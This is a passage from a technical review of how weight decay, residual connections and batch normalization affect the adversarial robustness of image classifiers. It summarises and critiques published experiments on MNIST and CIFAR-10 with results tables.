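| MLP | Adversarial | Weight decay | 97.44 | 94.09 | 93.92 |
| MLP | Adversarial | WEISSI | 98.09 | 95.32 | 95.19 |
| CNN | Adversarial | Weight decay | 98.98 | 97.69 | 97.67 |
| CNN | Adversarial | WEISSI | 98.97 | 97.75 | 97.74 |

WEISSI gained about two percentage points under standard training and just over one for the adversarially trained MLP. For the adversarially trained CNN, the difference was within the variation between runs. The limit of 0.03 is also small for MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25.

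Liu and colleagues trained WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, and a variant of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. A residual network adds each block's input to its output through a shortcut. In the variant WEISSI CA, each block instead takes a weighted average of the two, which limits how input gradients grow with depth. They ran three trials for each setting and reported the model with the median test accuracy.

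| Network, training | Method | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD-10, ε = 0.03 | PGD-10, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, standard | Weight decay | 90.72 | 24.43 | 26.11 | 47.36 | 13.13 | 27.67 |
| VGG16, standard | WEISSI | 91.06 | 25.97 | 27.29 | 47.52 | 16.23 | 28.57 |
| VGG16, adversarial | Weight decay | 87.64 | 23.69 | 39.68 | 69.18 | 27.67 | 65.11 |
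| VGG16, adversarial | WEISSI | 88.06 | 24.78 | 40.71 | 70.27 | 28.89 | 66.17 |
| WRN-28-10, standard | Weight decay | 92.22 | 14.50 | 20.04 | 47.18 | 2.03 | 21.25 |
| WRN-28-10, standard | WEISSI | 92.45 | 23.64 | 28.50 | 50.34 | 3.03 | 16.71 |
| WRN-28-10, standard | WEISSI CA | 89.06 | 24.28 | 28.89 | 53.17 | 12.40 | 30.87 |
| WRN-28-10, adversarial | Weight decay | 89.44 | 37.57 | 51.10 | 74.23 | 41.01 | 72.56 |
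| WRN-28-10, adversarial | WEISSI | 89.90 | 41.71 | 55.14 | 75.18 | 44.15 | 73.51 |
| WRN-28-10, adversarial | WEISSI CA | 87.69 | 42.23 | 55.22 | 72.33 | 45.39 | 70.19 |

On VGG16, WEISSI beat weight decay in every column, usually by about one point. On WRN-28-10 with standard training, it did much better than weight decay against larger FGSM attacks but scored 4.5 points lower against PGD-10 at ε = 0.01. Adversarial training helped far more than switching regularizers. Under PGD-10 at ε = 0.03, it raised the weight decay model's accuracy from 2% to 41%, while replacing weight decay with WEISSI added one point to the standard model and three to the adversarially trained one.

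WEISSI CA was the most robust variant at ε = 0.03, but it lost 3.2 points of clean accuracy under standard training and 1.8 under adversarial training. After adversarial training, it was also worse than weight decay against both attacks at ε = 0.01. Some of its advantage under standard training probably comes from the averaging in its blocks. Liu and colleagues also tested Parseval networks, which keep each weight matrix close to orthogonal, with and without this averaging. Against PGD-10 at ε = 0.01, averaging raised the Parseval networks' accuracy from 12.78% to 27.90%, about as much as it raised WEISSI's. Liu and colleagues did not report weight decay with averaging, which would have separated the effect of averaging from that of WEISSI itself.

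They repeated the standard training with a different loss, which pulls each image's features toward a fixed centre for its class. On VGG16, WEISSI raised accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 0.03 from 12.59% to 22.31%. On WRN-28-10, the two regularizers were nearly equal, at 60.51% for weight decay and 60.67% for WEISSI. The WRN-28-10 figures look too high for networks without adversarial training. Tripling ε from 0.01 to 0.03 lowered accuracy under weight decay by only 2.5 points, from 63.02%, which suggests that the attack was missing adversarial examples that exist.

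All of these comparisons use one-step FGSM and ten-step PGD, and none uses AutoAttack. The regularizers can also leave the logits at different scales, which affects PGD.

Liu and colleagues also trained WRN-28-10 with each of WEISSI CA's two terms alone. The product of norms, meant to fix the rescaling problem, helped against FGSM, while the sparsity term helped against PGD, the stronger attack.

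## Residual connections and normalization layers

Most modern image classifiers have residual connections, normalization layers, or both, and neither fits the scaling rule, called homogeneity, behind the theorems so far. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a ReLU network is homogeneous if it has no residual connections and no bias terms after the first hidden layer. A residual connection lets part of the signal bypass the weights of the layers it skips. A normalization layer rescales its inputs to a fixed spread, which cancels the size of the weights just before it.

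### What decay does to a network with shortcuts

In a network with one input x and two weights, a and b, the first layer computes b·ReLU(x) and the second multiplies the result by a, so the output has slope a·b for positive x. A residual version adds x to the first layer's output, which changes that slope to a(1 + b).

| Value of both weights | Slope without the shortcut | Slope with the shortcut |
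|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Halving both weights divides the first slope by exactly four, as expected in a homogeneous network of degree 2. The second slope, a(1 + b) = a + ab, doesn't scale by a fixed power because it adds a term of degree 1 to a term of degree 2. The degree-1 term comes from the shortcut and dominates as the weights shrink.

In a deep residual network, each block adds the output of a small branch, usually two weight layers, to the block's input. The gradient of a logit with respect to the image is then a product of the form

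A · (I + B₁)(I + B₂) … (I + B_L) · v,

where A comes from the first layer, v from the last layer, and B_l describes how branch l responds to a small change in its input. The identity matrix I is the shortcut. Weight decay on the branches shrinks the B_l, and the product in the middle approaches I instead of zero.

Suppose a residual network has ten blocks, and the spectral norms of the two matrices in each block's branch multiply to 0.1. The product of the blocks' Jacobians then multiplies the length of any vector by a factor between 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. Halving all twenty branch matrices narrows this range to between 0.78 and 1.28. In a plain network, halving the weights of twenty layers would divide the gradient by about a million.

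Weight decay pushes a residual network toward the identity, but the identity does not have the smallest possible slope, because a branch can cancel part of the shortcut. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, the slope is 0.5. Halving b raises it to 0.75, so decay makes this network more sensitive to its input.

Shrinking the residual branches also moves the decision boundary, which cannot happen when all the weights of a homogeneous network shrink by the same factor. Suppose the score is x₁ + b·ReLU(x₂), where x₁ arrives through the shortcut and a positive score means class A. With b = −2, the class A point (1, 0.2) is 0.27 from the boundary, and halving b increases the distance to 0.57. But with b = 2, halving b reduces the distance of the class A point (−0.1, 0.3) from 0.22 to 0.14. Weight decay pulls the network toward a simpler one with weaker branches, and whether that moves an example farther from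 the boundary depends on the data.

### Scale in residual networks

Weight decay on the residual branches does not stop the logits from growing. Liu and Chan note that training can reduce the cross-entropy of a residual network by scaling up the final classification layer. As in the linear example, this scaling leaves the effective margin unchanged. Decay on the final layer can turn the decision boundary away from the data in feature space, but that need not increase the distance from an image to the boundary in input space.

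Shortcuts also restrict the rescaling between layers described in the previous section. In an appendix on residual networks, Liu and colleagues factor the scale of each branch out of its block, but they have to assume that the shortcut has an adjustable multiplier, which an ordinary shortcut lacks. With an ordinary shortcut, scale can still move between the two matrices of one branch, or between the first and last layers, but not from one branch to another. Doubling a branch's strength therefore doubles the smallest possible weight decay penalty for that branch, as in a two-layer network, regardless of the number of blocks.

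This gives a limit on sensitivity that does not depend on depth. For fully connected branches, the strength of a branch is at most half the sum of its two squared Frobenius norms. If S is the sum of all squared branch weights, the middle product can lengthen a vector by at most

(1 + β₁)(1 + β₂) … (1 + β_L) ≤ e^(S/2),

where β_l is the product of the spectral norms in branch l. For S = 2 the limit is 2.7, but for S = 200 it is about 10⁴³, so the guarantee is useless for large branches.

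Liu and colleagues derived a different bound, 2^L σ, by multiplying out the L brackets into 2^L terms and bounding each term by the same number σ. For the averaging blocks of WEISSI CA, whose two weights add up to 1, the bound is σ, and they concluded that averaging removes the exponential dependence on depth.

This conclusion does not establish greater robustness. In the ten-block example, σ is at least 1 because one of the terms is the identity, so the bound for ordinary blocks is at least 1,024, although the true factor cannot exceed 2.6. Also, if every block in a network without biases takes an equal average instead of a sum, the features before the last layer shrink by a factor of 2^L for the same weights. The logits and their gradient shrink by the same factor, so the decision boundary does not move. Any gain from averaging, such as the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments with WRN-28-10,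 must therefore come from its effect on training.

### Margin theory with shortcuts

Lyu and Li's theorem on growing normalized margins requires a homogeneous network. In *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) replaced homogeneity's single scaling factor with a separate rate for each weight. A network is quasi-homogeneous if scaling its weights at some choice of rates multiplies its output by the same factor at every input. For the slope a(1 + b), multiplying a by c and leaving b alone multiplies the output by c, so a has rate 1 and b has rate 0.

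Kunin and colleagues' theorem concerns gradient flow without weight decay, after the network has fitted its training data. Training then tends toward a KKT point of a problem that minimizes the norm of only the parameters with the highest rate, while keeping every logit margin at least 1. For an ordinary fully connected network with biases, these may be only the last layer's biases. They also give simple examples in which minimizing the norm of only some parameters makes a network less robust.

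The theorem assumes that weights with decay rate 0 converge, but they may not. Suppose the small residual network trains on one class A example at x = 1. Gradient flow changes a at a rate proportional to 1 + b and b at a rate proportional to a, so a² − (1 + b)² stays constant while both weights grow without limit.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers this case. In a homogeneous network of degree M, multiplying each weight by the output's gradient with respect to it and summing the products gives exactly M times the output. Its results allow an error in this identity that grows more slowly than the M-th power of the weight norm. In the small residual network, M is 2 and the error is a. The training loss must also fall low enough to offset the error. With one example, the logit margin must exceed the weight norm, as it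 already does at a = b = 1, where the margin is 2 and the norm is 1.41.

Under these conditions, Cai and colleagues proved that the normalized margin rises almost steadily, that the weights converge to a single direction, and that this direction satisfies the KKT conditions of a margin problem. That problem replaces the original network with the limit of its output, divided by the M-th power of the weight norm, as the weights grow to infinity. For a + ab, only ab remains in the limit, so the shortcut term a disappears.

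At practical values of λ, the shortcut still contributes substantially to the margin. The rough formula given earlier yields a logit margin of 7.6 for λ = 0.0005. The smallest weights that give the residual network this margin are about a = 2.5 and b = 2, so the shortcut alone supplies a third of it. Even in the limit, the theorem describes a large normalized margin, and Vardi and colleagues' examples show that input margins can still be tiny.

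### Weights whose size does not matter

During training, batch normalization takes each unit's values over the current batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. At test time, it replaces the batch mean and variance with averages stored during training.

Suppose a unit has the values 1, 3 and 5 on a batch of three images. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.63, so the normalized values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling the unit's incoming weights gives 2, 6 and 10, which normalize to the same three numbers. These weights are called scale-invariant because, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their size doesn't affect the output, the loss or the decision boundary. Weight decay can therefore shrink them, even by 90%, without changing the network's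 predictions.

The size of these weights still affects training. If multiplying w by c leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w. Doubling ‖w‖ therefore halves the step that plain gradient descent takes, and cuts the step relative to ‖w‖ to a quarter. The effective learning rate, which governs how fast the direction of w changes, is thus proportional to α/‖w‖², where α is the ordinary learning rate. Weight decay raises the effective learning rate by keeping ‖w‖ small. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, credit this account to van Laarhoven's *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) and to *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* by Zhang and colleagues (2019).

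### How fast the weights turn

Weight decay and the gradient steps eventually reach a balance. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning*, show that the gradient is always perpendicular to a scale-invariant weight vector. Since the loss is the same at cw for every c, its derivative with respect to c is zero, and at c = 1 that derivative is w · ∇loss. Without decay, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared norm after one step as

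‖w‖² + α²‖∇loss‖²,

so the norm can only grow. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the step first multiplies w by 1 − αλ, and the new squared norm is

(1 − αλ)²‖w‖² + α²‖∇loss‖².

The norm stops changing when the shrinkage, approximately 2αλ‖w‖², equals the growth, α²‖∇loss‖². Rearranging gives

α‖∇loss‖ / ‖w‖ ≈ √(2αλ).

The left side is the length of the gradient step relative to the length of the weight vector. Because the two are perpendicular, it is also the angle, in radians, by which the weights turn in one step. At α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is √0.0001 = 0.01 radian, or about 0.6°. The angle does not depend on the size of the gradient, so layers with large and small gradients turn at the same rate. At this balance, it depends only on the product αλ, so quadrupling λ has the same effect on it as quadrupling the learning rate.

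If the gradient's size depends only on ‖w‖, the fourth power of the norm approaches its balance at a rate of 4αλ per step. With the values above, the gap shrinks to 37% of its initial size in 5,000 steps, or 13 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 immediately cuts the angle tenfold, to 0.001 radian. The angle's new balance is 0.0032, but the approach is ten times slower. Many training runs end before another 128 epochs have passed, and even then the angle would be only 0.0015.

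Without decay, the weight norm in a normalized network keeps growing, and the angle by which each step rotates the weights shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. Turning off decay therefore amounts to choosing a different learning-rate schedule. If robustness changes, a change in the learning rate might have produced the same effect. To distinguish the effect of decay from that of the learning rate, an experiment would have to tune the learning rate separately with and without decay.

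### What still sets the logit scale

The final classification layer usually has no normalization after it, so its weights and biases set the scale of the logits. So do the gains and shifts of any normalization layer whose output reaches the classifier without another normalization. Decay on these parameters shrinks the logits, so more examples continue to influence training, as in a linear classifier. Kunin and colleagues' margin theorem is consistent with this. For ResNet-18, which uses batch normalization, the norm that training implicitly minimizes contains only the last layer's weights and biases.

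Earlier layers can still make the network sensitive to its input, and decay on their weights does little to prevent it. Sun and colleagues write a batch-normalized unit as an ordinary unit with the effective weights

(gain) · w / (standard deviation of the unit's value over the batch).

The length of the effective weight vector is the gain divided by the standard deviation of the data along the direction of w. Suppose a unit's inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another. With a gain of 1, the effective weights have length 1 if w points in the first direction and length 100 if it points in the second. Without normalization, the weights in the second direction would have to be 100 times as large, and their L2 penalty would be 10,000 times as large. Batch normalization supplies the factor of 100 without increasing the penalty.

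After Tanay and Griffin normalized each pixel, their linear classifier tilted toward low-variance directions despite the L2 penalty. Batch normalization may have a similar effect inside a deep network, but this argument concerns a single unit and does not prove that training produces this tilt.

### Batch normalization and adversarial attacks

Galloway and colleagues compared networks with and without batch normalization. On CIFAR-10 they used VGG8, an eight-layer convolutional network without shortcuts, and WRN-28-10. They compared the standard WRN-28-10 with a version that uses Fixup, a way of choosing the starting weights so that residual networks can train without normalization. The Fixup version still has one batch normalization layer, just before the classifier. All figures are percentages, and the attack is PGD-20.

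| Network | Batch normalization | Clean | Random noise | PGD, L∞ | PGD, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8 | No | 87.9 | 79 | 52.9 | 65.6 |
| VGG8 | Yes | 88.7 | 73 | 35.7 | 59.7 |
| WRN-28-10 | One layer | 94.6 | 69 | 20.3 | 9.4 |
| WRN-28-10 | Yes | 95.9 | 58 | 14.9 | 8.3 |

Batch normalization raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered every other figure. The largest loss was 17 points, for VGG8 under the L∞ attack. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, VGG8 lost 17 points under the L∞ attack and 20 under the L2 attack.

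Galloway and colleagues' attacks are weaker than they look. Their L∞ limit of ε = 0.03 resembles the common 8/255 ≈ 0.031, but they first standardized the images to zero mean and unit variance, and their attack treats CIFAR-10 pixels as ranging from −2 to 2. An ε of 0.03 is 0.0075 of that range, or about 2/255. Their networks without batch normalization therefore kept 53% and 20% accuracy under a quarter of the usual perturbation, so they are far from robust. On ImageNet, the attacks used ε = 0.01, which is less than one brightness step.

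At least one of the L2 figures must also be too high. The L2 limit was ε√n, where n is the number of inputs, so it permitted every change that the L∞ limit permitted. A perfect L2 attack could not leave VGG8 with higher accuracy than the L∞ attack did, but the actual L2 attack did so both with and without batch normalization. Galloway and colleagues wrote that they did not intend a formal security evaluation.

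The L∞ gap persisted in other tests. Batch normalization allows larger learning rates, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with an initial rate of 0.1 for the normalized networks and 0.01 for the others, training for up to 350 epochs. Accuracy under the L∞ attack was 15 points lower with batch normalization for VGG8, 10 for VGG11 and 12 for VGG13. Among pretrained ImageNet networks, top-five accuracy under attack was 9 to 11 points lower with batch normalization. Some of the same networks were more accurate under random noise with batch normalization than without it, so noise and attacks do not always give the same ranking.

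Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in a side test with WRN-28-10. With batch normalization, the network's clean accuracy was 95.09%, but FGSM at ε = 0.01 on pixel values between 0 and 1 reduced it to 34.24%. Their weight decay model without batch normalization had 47.18% accuracy under the same attack.

Galloway and colleagues attribute the drop in robustness to lost information. Normalization gives every unit the same mean and variance at the start of training, whatever their original differences, and makes each image's representation depend on the rest of the batch. They argue that stacked layers amplify these effects until distances between representations no longer reflect distances between images. Their accuracy comparisons show the drop in robustness but do not test this explanation against the alternatives.

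### Weight decay and input dimension

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks Increases With Input Dimension* (2018) that vulnerability grows roughly as the square root of the input dimension. Galloway and colleagues objected that the networks behind this result used batch normalization, and tested whether weight decay could remove the trend.

They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 pixels to as much as 112 × 112 by copying pixels. They first trained a linear classifier for 50 epochs and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.1. They reported the results for larger images relative to the smallest ones, and the table converts them to percentages.

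| Image width | λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | none | 92.4 | 54 |
| 56 | none | 92.5 | 18 |
| 56 | 0.01 | 92.3 | 53 |
| 84 | none | 92.2 | 5 |
| 84 | 0.0225 | 92.0 | 52 |
| 112 | none | 91.7 | 5 |
| 112 | 0.05 | 91.2 | 54 |

Doubling the image width cut accuracy under attack to a third without weight decay but hardly changed it with weight decay. Weight decay lowered clean accuracy on the largest images by about one percentage point.

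Enlarging images by copying pixels need not make a classifier more vulnerable. Doubling the width and height turns each pixel into four identical ones. A classifier that divides each original weight equally among the four copies gives the same logits, and its absolute weights have the same sum, so FGSM lowers its margins by the same amount. Training without weight decay goes past that solution because the weight on each copy receives the same gradient as the original weight would. The sum of the four weights therefore moves four times as far per step, as if the learning rate were four times as large. The classifier ends up further along the path on which weights grow, and in Wu and Yu's experiments the average margin falls.

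By the same arithmetic, λ should grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Four weights of size w/4 have a squared norm of w²/4, a quarter of that of a single weight w, so λ must be four times as large to keep the penalty the same. Galloway and colleagues' values of λ nearly follow this rule. From width 56 to 84, the number of pixels and λ both rise by a factor of 2.25. From 56 to 112, the number of pixels rises by a factor of 4 and λ by a factor of 5.

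The classifier for the smallest images, at 28 pixels, was trained without weight decay, so some of the accuracy recovered in the comparison may be a general benefit of decay that this classifier would have gained too. A second experiment supports this suspicion. Galloway and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers, with or without batch normalization in one of them, and reused the values of λ from the linear classifier. They attacked it using 100 steps and ε = 0.1 with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps.

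| Image width | Batch normalization | Clean, no decay | BIM, no decay | Clean, with decay | BIM, with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | No | 97.95 | 66.7 | – | – |
| 28 | Yes | 97.88 | 22.9 | – | – |
| 56 | No | 98.19 | 53.2 | 97.62 | 87.9 |
| 56 | Yes | 98.22 | 8.6 | 96.23 | 66.2 |
| 84 | No | 98.27 | 47.6 | 96.99 | 87.9 |
| 84 | Yes | 98.28 | 6.1 | 93.30 | 65.1 |

Networks trained with weight decay were more robust on the larger images than networks trained without it were on the smallest, so decay did more than cancel the effect of image size. With decay, accuracy under attack stayed at 87.9% between image widths 56 and 84 when the network had no batch normalization, and fell by only a percentage point when it did. This suggests that decay, rather than the absence of batch normalization, removed the dependence on image size.

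Decay also raised the batch-normalized networks' accuracy under attack by almost 60 points, more than it did for the other networks. This is consistent with scale invariance, because only one hidden layer had normalization, so decay could still limit the rest of the network. Galloway and colleagues make the same point about networks whose last layer has no normalization. But decay also reduced clean accuracy more in the batch-normalized networks than in the others, with a loss of five points at width 84.

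These are large gains for weight decay, but they were measured on MNIST with a λ at least twenty times the common 0.0005. The attack is also mild. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 on standardized images is about 0.03 on that scale, an eighth of the limit Goodfellow and colleagues used. Galloway and colleagues did not vary weight decay in their CIFAR-10 comparison, so the experiments don't show whether weight decay would help a deep network as much on photographs.

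### Other explanations and later tests

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, present evidence that batch normalization makes networks rely more on non-robust features. These features help to predict the class, but a small perturbation can reverse their association with it. The paper also presents evidence that networks learn mainly robust features early in training and non-robust ones later. Greater reliance on non-robust features would explain why batch normalization raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness.

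In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) instead blame the averages that batch normalization stores for use at test time. An attack shifts the distribution of each unit's values, so averages from clean images no longer fit. When they replaced the stored values with the mean and variance of the attacked batch, the accuracy of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 0.02 rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. The gain for VGG16 was only four points. The result supports their explanation only if the attack targets the network with the new statistics, since perturbations made for the original network may fail simply because the network has changed. Using batch statistics also requires a large batch of test images, so Awais and colleagues proposed a modified normalization layer, RobustNorm.

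Networks with batch normalization can still be robust, and engineers still use it in adversarial training. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) adversarially trained only the batch normalization layers of networks already trained on CIFAR-10. This gave moderate robustness, but training only those layers in a network with random weights did not. The layers' gains and shifts can evidently make better use of features that the network already has, but they cannot make random features robust.

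Sun and colleagues tested weight decay by training ResNet-101, a 101-layer residual network, with four kinds of normalization: batch normalization; layer and group normalization, which average over units within one image; and weight normalization, which rescales the weights. The table gives accuracy under BIM in percent.

| Normalization | CIFAR-10, no decay | CIFAR-10, decay | CIFAR-100, no decay | CIFAR-100, decay |
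|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 53.8 | 60.0 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Group | 57.9 | 58.2 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| Layer | 52.5 | 53.3 | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| Weight | 50.3 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 19.7 |

Decay helped in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Sun and colleagues argue that normalization lets the weights grow, that large weights amplify an attack, and that decay limits this growth. But increasing the norm of a scale-invariant weight vector cannot amplify an attack, as their own analysis implies. The gains could come from decay on the last layer, from the change in effective learning rate, or from chance. Several of their clean accuracies, such as 96.87% and 93.75%, are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a very small test sample. With 32 images, misclassifying one more image lowers accuracy by about three points, as much as most of the differences in the table.

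## Experiments with weight decay as the only defence

Researchers test weight decay on its own by training the same network on unmodified images at different values of λ and then attacking each version. The early tests, published between 2013 and 2018, mostly used handwritten digits and networks with a few layers. They all predate AutoAttack, so their robust accuracies may be too high.

### Linear classifiers and sigmoid networks

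Szegedy and colleagues ran one of these experiments in the paper that introduced adversarial examples, training three linear classifiers on MNIST with λ set to 0.0001, 0.01 and 1. Their penalty was λ‖w‖²/k, where k is the number of units in the layer, so with ten output units, λ = 1 means a penalty of 0.1‖w‖².

Their attack looks for the smallest successful change, with no limit ε on its size, so they reported the average distortion needed to bring training accuracy to zero. Distortion is the root mean square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying it by √784 = 28 gives the L2 length of the change.

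| Model | λ | Test error | Average distortion | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear | 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features, then a classifier | 10⁻⁶ | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

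Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the distortion by about 60% and the test error by two percentage points. Raising it to 1 added another 40% to the distortion but more than ten points to the error. Szegedy and colleagues chose λ = 1 as an extreme case to see whether adversarial examples would still exist, and found that they did.

The three linear classifiers also differed in how they responded to one another's adversarial examples. Images altered to fool the classifier with λ = 0.0001 hardly affected the one with λ = 1, which misclassified 22.7% of them, compared with 21.2% of ordinary training images. Images altered to fool the classifier with λ = 1 gave the one with λ = 0.0001 an error of 71.9%. These changes were more than twice as large, but random noise twice as large as these caused an error of only 15.6%, so the direction of the changes mattered as well as their size. This fits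 Tanay and Griffin's account, in which strong decay turns the weights toward the line between the class means, so that an attacker has to make one digit look more like another.

The networks with hidden layers fitted all or nearly all of the training images. The two sigmoid networks needed about as much distortion as the linear classifier with the weakest decay. But Szegedy and colleagues did not vary λ for these networks, so their table does not show how decay affects networks with hidden layers. The autoencoder model, whose features came from learning to reconstruct images, needed more distortion than either sigmoid network despite having no more decay, so other aspects of the design matter.

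*Persistent Classification* (2024) repeats the experiment on MNIST with 300 adversarial examples for each network. Once the networks had enough parameters, the average distortion needed to fool them tended to be smaller.

### An L1 penalty on a maxout network

Goodfellow and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on the first layer of a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. With a coefficient of 0.0025, training on MNIST got stuck at an error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but gave no regularization benefit.

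Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, describe this brief test as the point at which researchers discarded regularization as a solution. They object that it amounted to a single number from a single trial. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report the network's size or the length of training, or make clear whether they combined the penalty with adversarial training. The reported number is also a training error, which does not measure accuracy under attack.

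The test suggests that a network with hidden layers tolerates less decay than a linear classifier. In the experiments on threes and sevens, a linear classifier trained successfully from random weights with an L1 coefficient of 3.25, which is 1,300 times the one used in this test. But the tasks differ, and the coefficients may not be defined the same way.

### LeNet on MNIST

Tanay and Griffin revisited the question with an L2 penalty and LeNet, a small convolutional network. They trained one version with λ = 0.0001 and another with λ = 0.1, both for 50 epochs with a batch size of 300, a learning rate of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9.

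In their convention, each step removes a fraction αλ of every weight, where α is the learning rate, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies the total effect by about ten. Training for 50 epochs on all 60,000 images takes 10,000 steps. Over that many steps, decay alone would shrink the weights by about 0.5% in the first version and by more than 99% in the second, so the experiment compares strong decay with practically none.

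Stronger decay lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2% and brought it close to the training error. It also made the weights smaller and the filters smoother, with some filters close to zero.

Tanay and Griffin attacked the networks by changing one image of each digit in small steps to raise the probability of the next digit, turning zeros into ones, ones into twos and so on. They stopped when that probability reached 95%. This rule could favour the network with strong decay, because smaller logits make 95% harder to reach even if the boundary is no farther away. To prevent this, they rescaled each network's logits so that its median confidence on test images was 95%.

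The perturbations were larger in L2 norm for the network with strong decay, and people could more easily recognize the target digit in them. This is evidence that decay changed the boundary and not just the scale of the logits. But the evidence comes from only ten images per network, and Tanay and Griffin did not report robust accuracy at any fixed ε. They concluded that high weight decay "is clearly not the panacea" but does help in simple setups.

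### Images that start as noise

A related attack starts from random noise instead of a photograph or digit. The attacker changes the noise until the network assigns it to a chosen class. If the network is confident in its prediction but the result still looks like noise to a person, the result is called a fooling image.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST with weight decay (λ = 0.5) and no adversarial training. They then took 100 steps of size 0.01 toward each digit. The resulting images resembled handwritten digits, and the network's confidence in them ranged from 35% to 52%. An unprotected network that Mądry and colleagues had released classified unrecognizable images with 100% confidence.

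Low confidence is weak evidence here, because strong decay shrinks the logits, which lowers the confidence of every prediction. The appearance of the images is more informative. The attacker had to draw something like the digit to make the network predict a class, which suggests that the network's features had changed. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) also compares digit classifiers with and without weight decay. The classifier with decay gave cleaner fooling images, and its performance fell more gradually under attack.

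Galloway, Taylor and Moussa thought that strong weight decay was sufficient on MNIST because the dataset has only a few simple classes and its training set covers them densely. For CIFAR-10, they combined weight decay with adversarial training.

### A four-layer network on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway and colleagues moved from linear classifiers to a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It has 184,800 weights and no biases, pooling or normalization, so it is homogeneous of degree 4. They trained it for 250 epochs with Adam, once with an L2 penalty at λ = 0.001 and once without.

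This experiment measures how much weight decay adds to adversarial training, rather than its effect as the only defence. Galloway and colleagues report that both versions switched to adversarial training after the first 50 epochs, using PGD with seven steps and ε = 8/255. They also attribute the rough texture of the filters learned without decay to PGD training.

Under PGD-20, the version with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate for ε below 16/255. The largest difference was 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255 the version without decay was more accurate, but accuracy had fallen to about 15%, compared with 10% for guessing.

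These gains are hard to interpret as greater robustness. Below 16/255, the curves for the two versions had similar slopes, with one lower than the other. If that gap already existed on clean images, weight decay had improved clean accuracy without slowing the loss of accuracy under attack. Galloway and colleagues do not state the clean accuracies alongside these differences.

The other detail, that both versions used label smoothing, could mean that the comparison understates the effect of decay. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower value, which discourages very large logits. Galloway and colleagues group it with weight decay because both make correctly classified examples contribute more to the loss. The version without decay therefore already had part of decay's benefit. Smaller logits also make it less likely that PGD failed because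 its gradients rounded to zero.

As with LeNet, decay produced smoother filters and reduced some to zero. The zeroed filters surprised Galloway and colleagues, because an L2 penalty is usually thought to make all weights small but none exactly zero. Rescaling between layers could explain them. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have norms a and b, rescaling them to have equal norms lowers their joint penalty to 2ab. The penalty is then proportional to the unit's contribution, ab, instead of the square of that contribution. This is much like an L1 penalty on whole units, which can eliminate a unit that contributes little.

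Weight decay did not make the network less confident about fooling images. The version without decay classified its ten fooling images with 32% to 63% confidence, and the version with decay classified its ten with 41% to 81%.

### Comparison with a WideResNet

Galloway and colleagues also compared their small network with the adversarially trained WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues, which has 32 layers and about 250 times as many parameters.

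Against L∞ attacks, the WideResNet was more accurate for perturbations up to about 40/255, five times the usual limit. The small network with weight decay did better against larger perturbations, but the small network's accuracy had already fallen to about 15% at 16/255, so it was near chance when it overtook the WideResNet.

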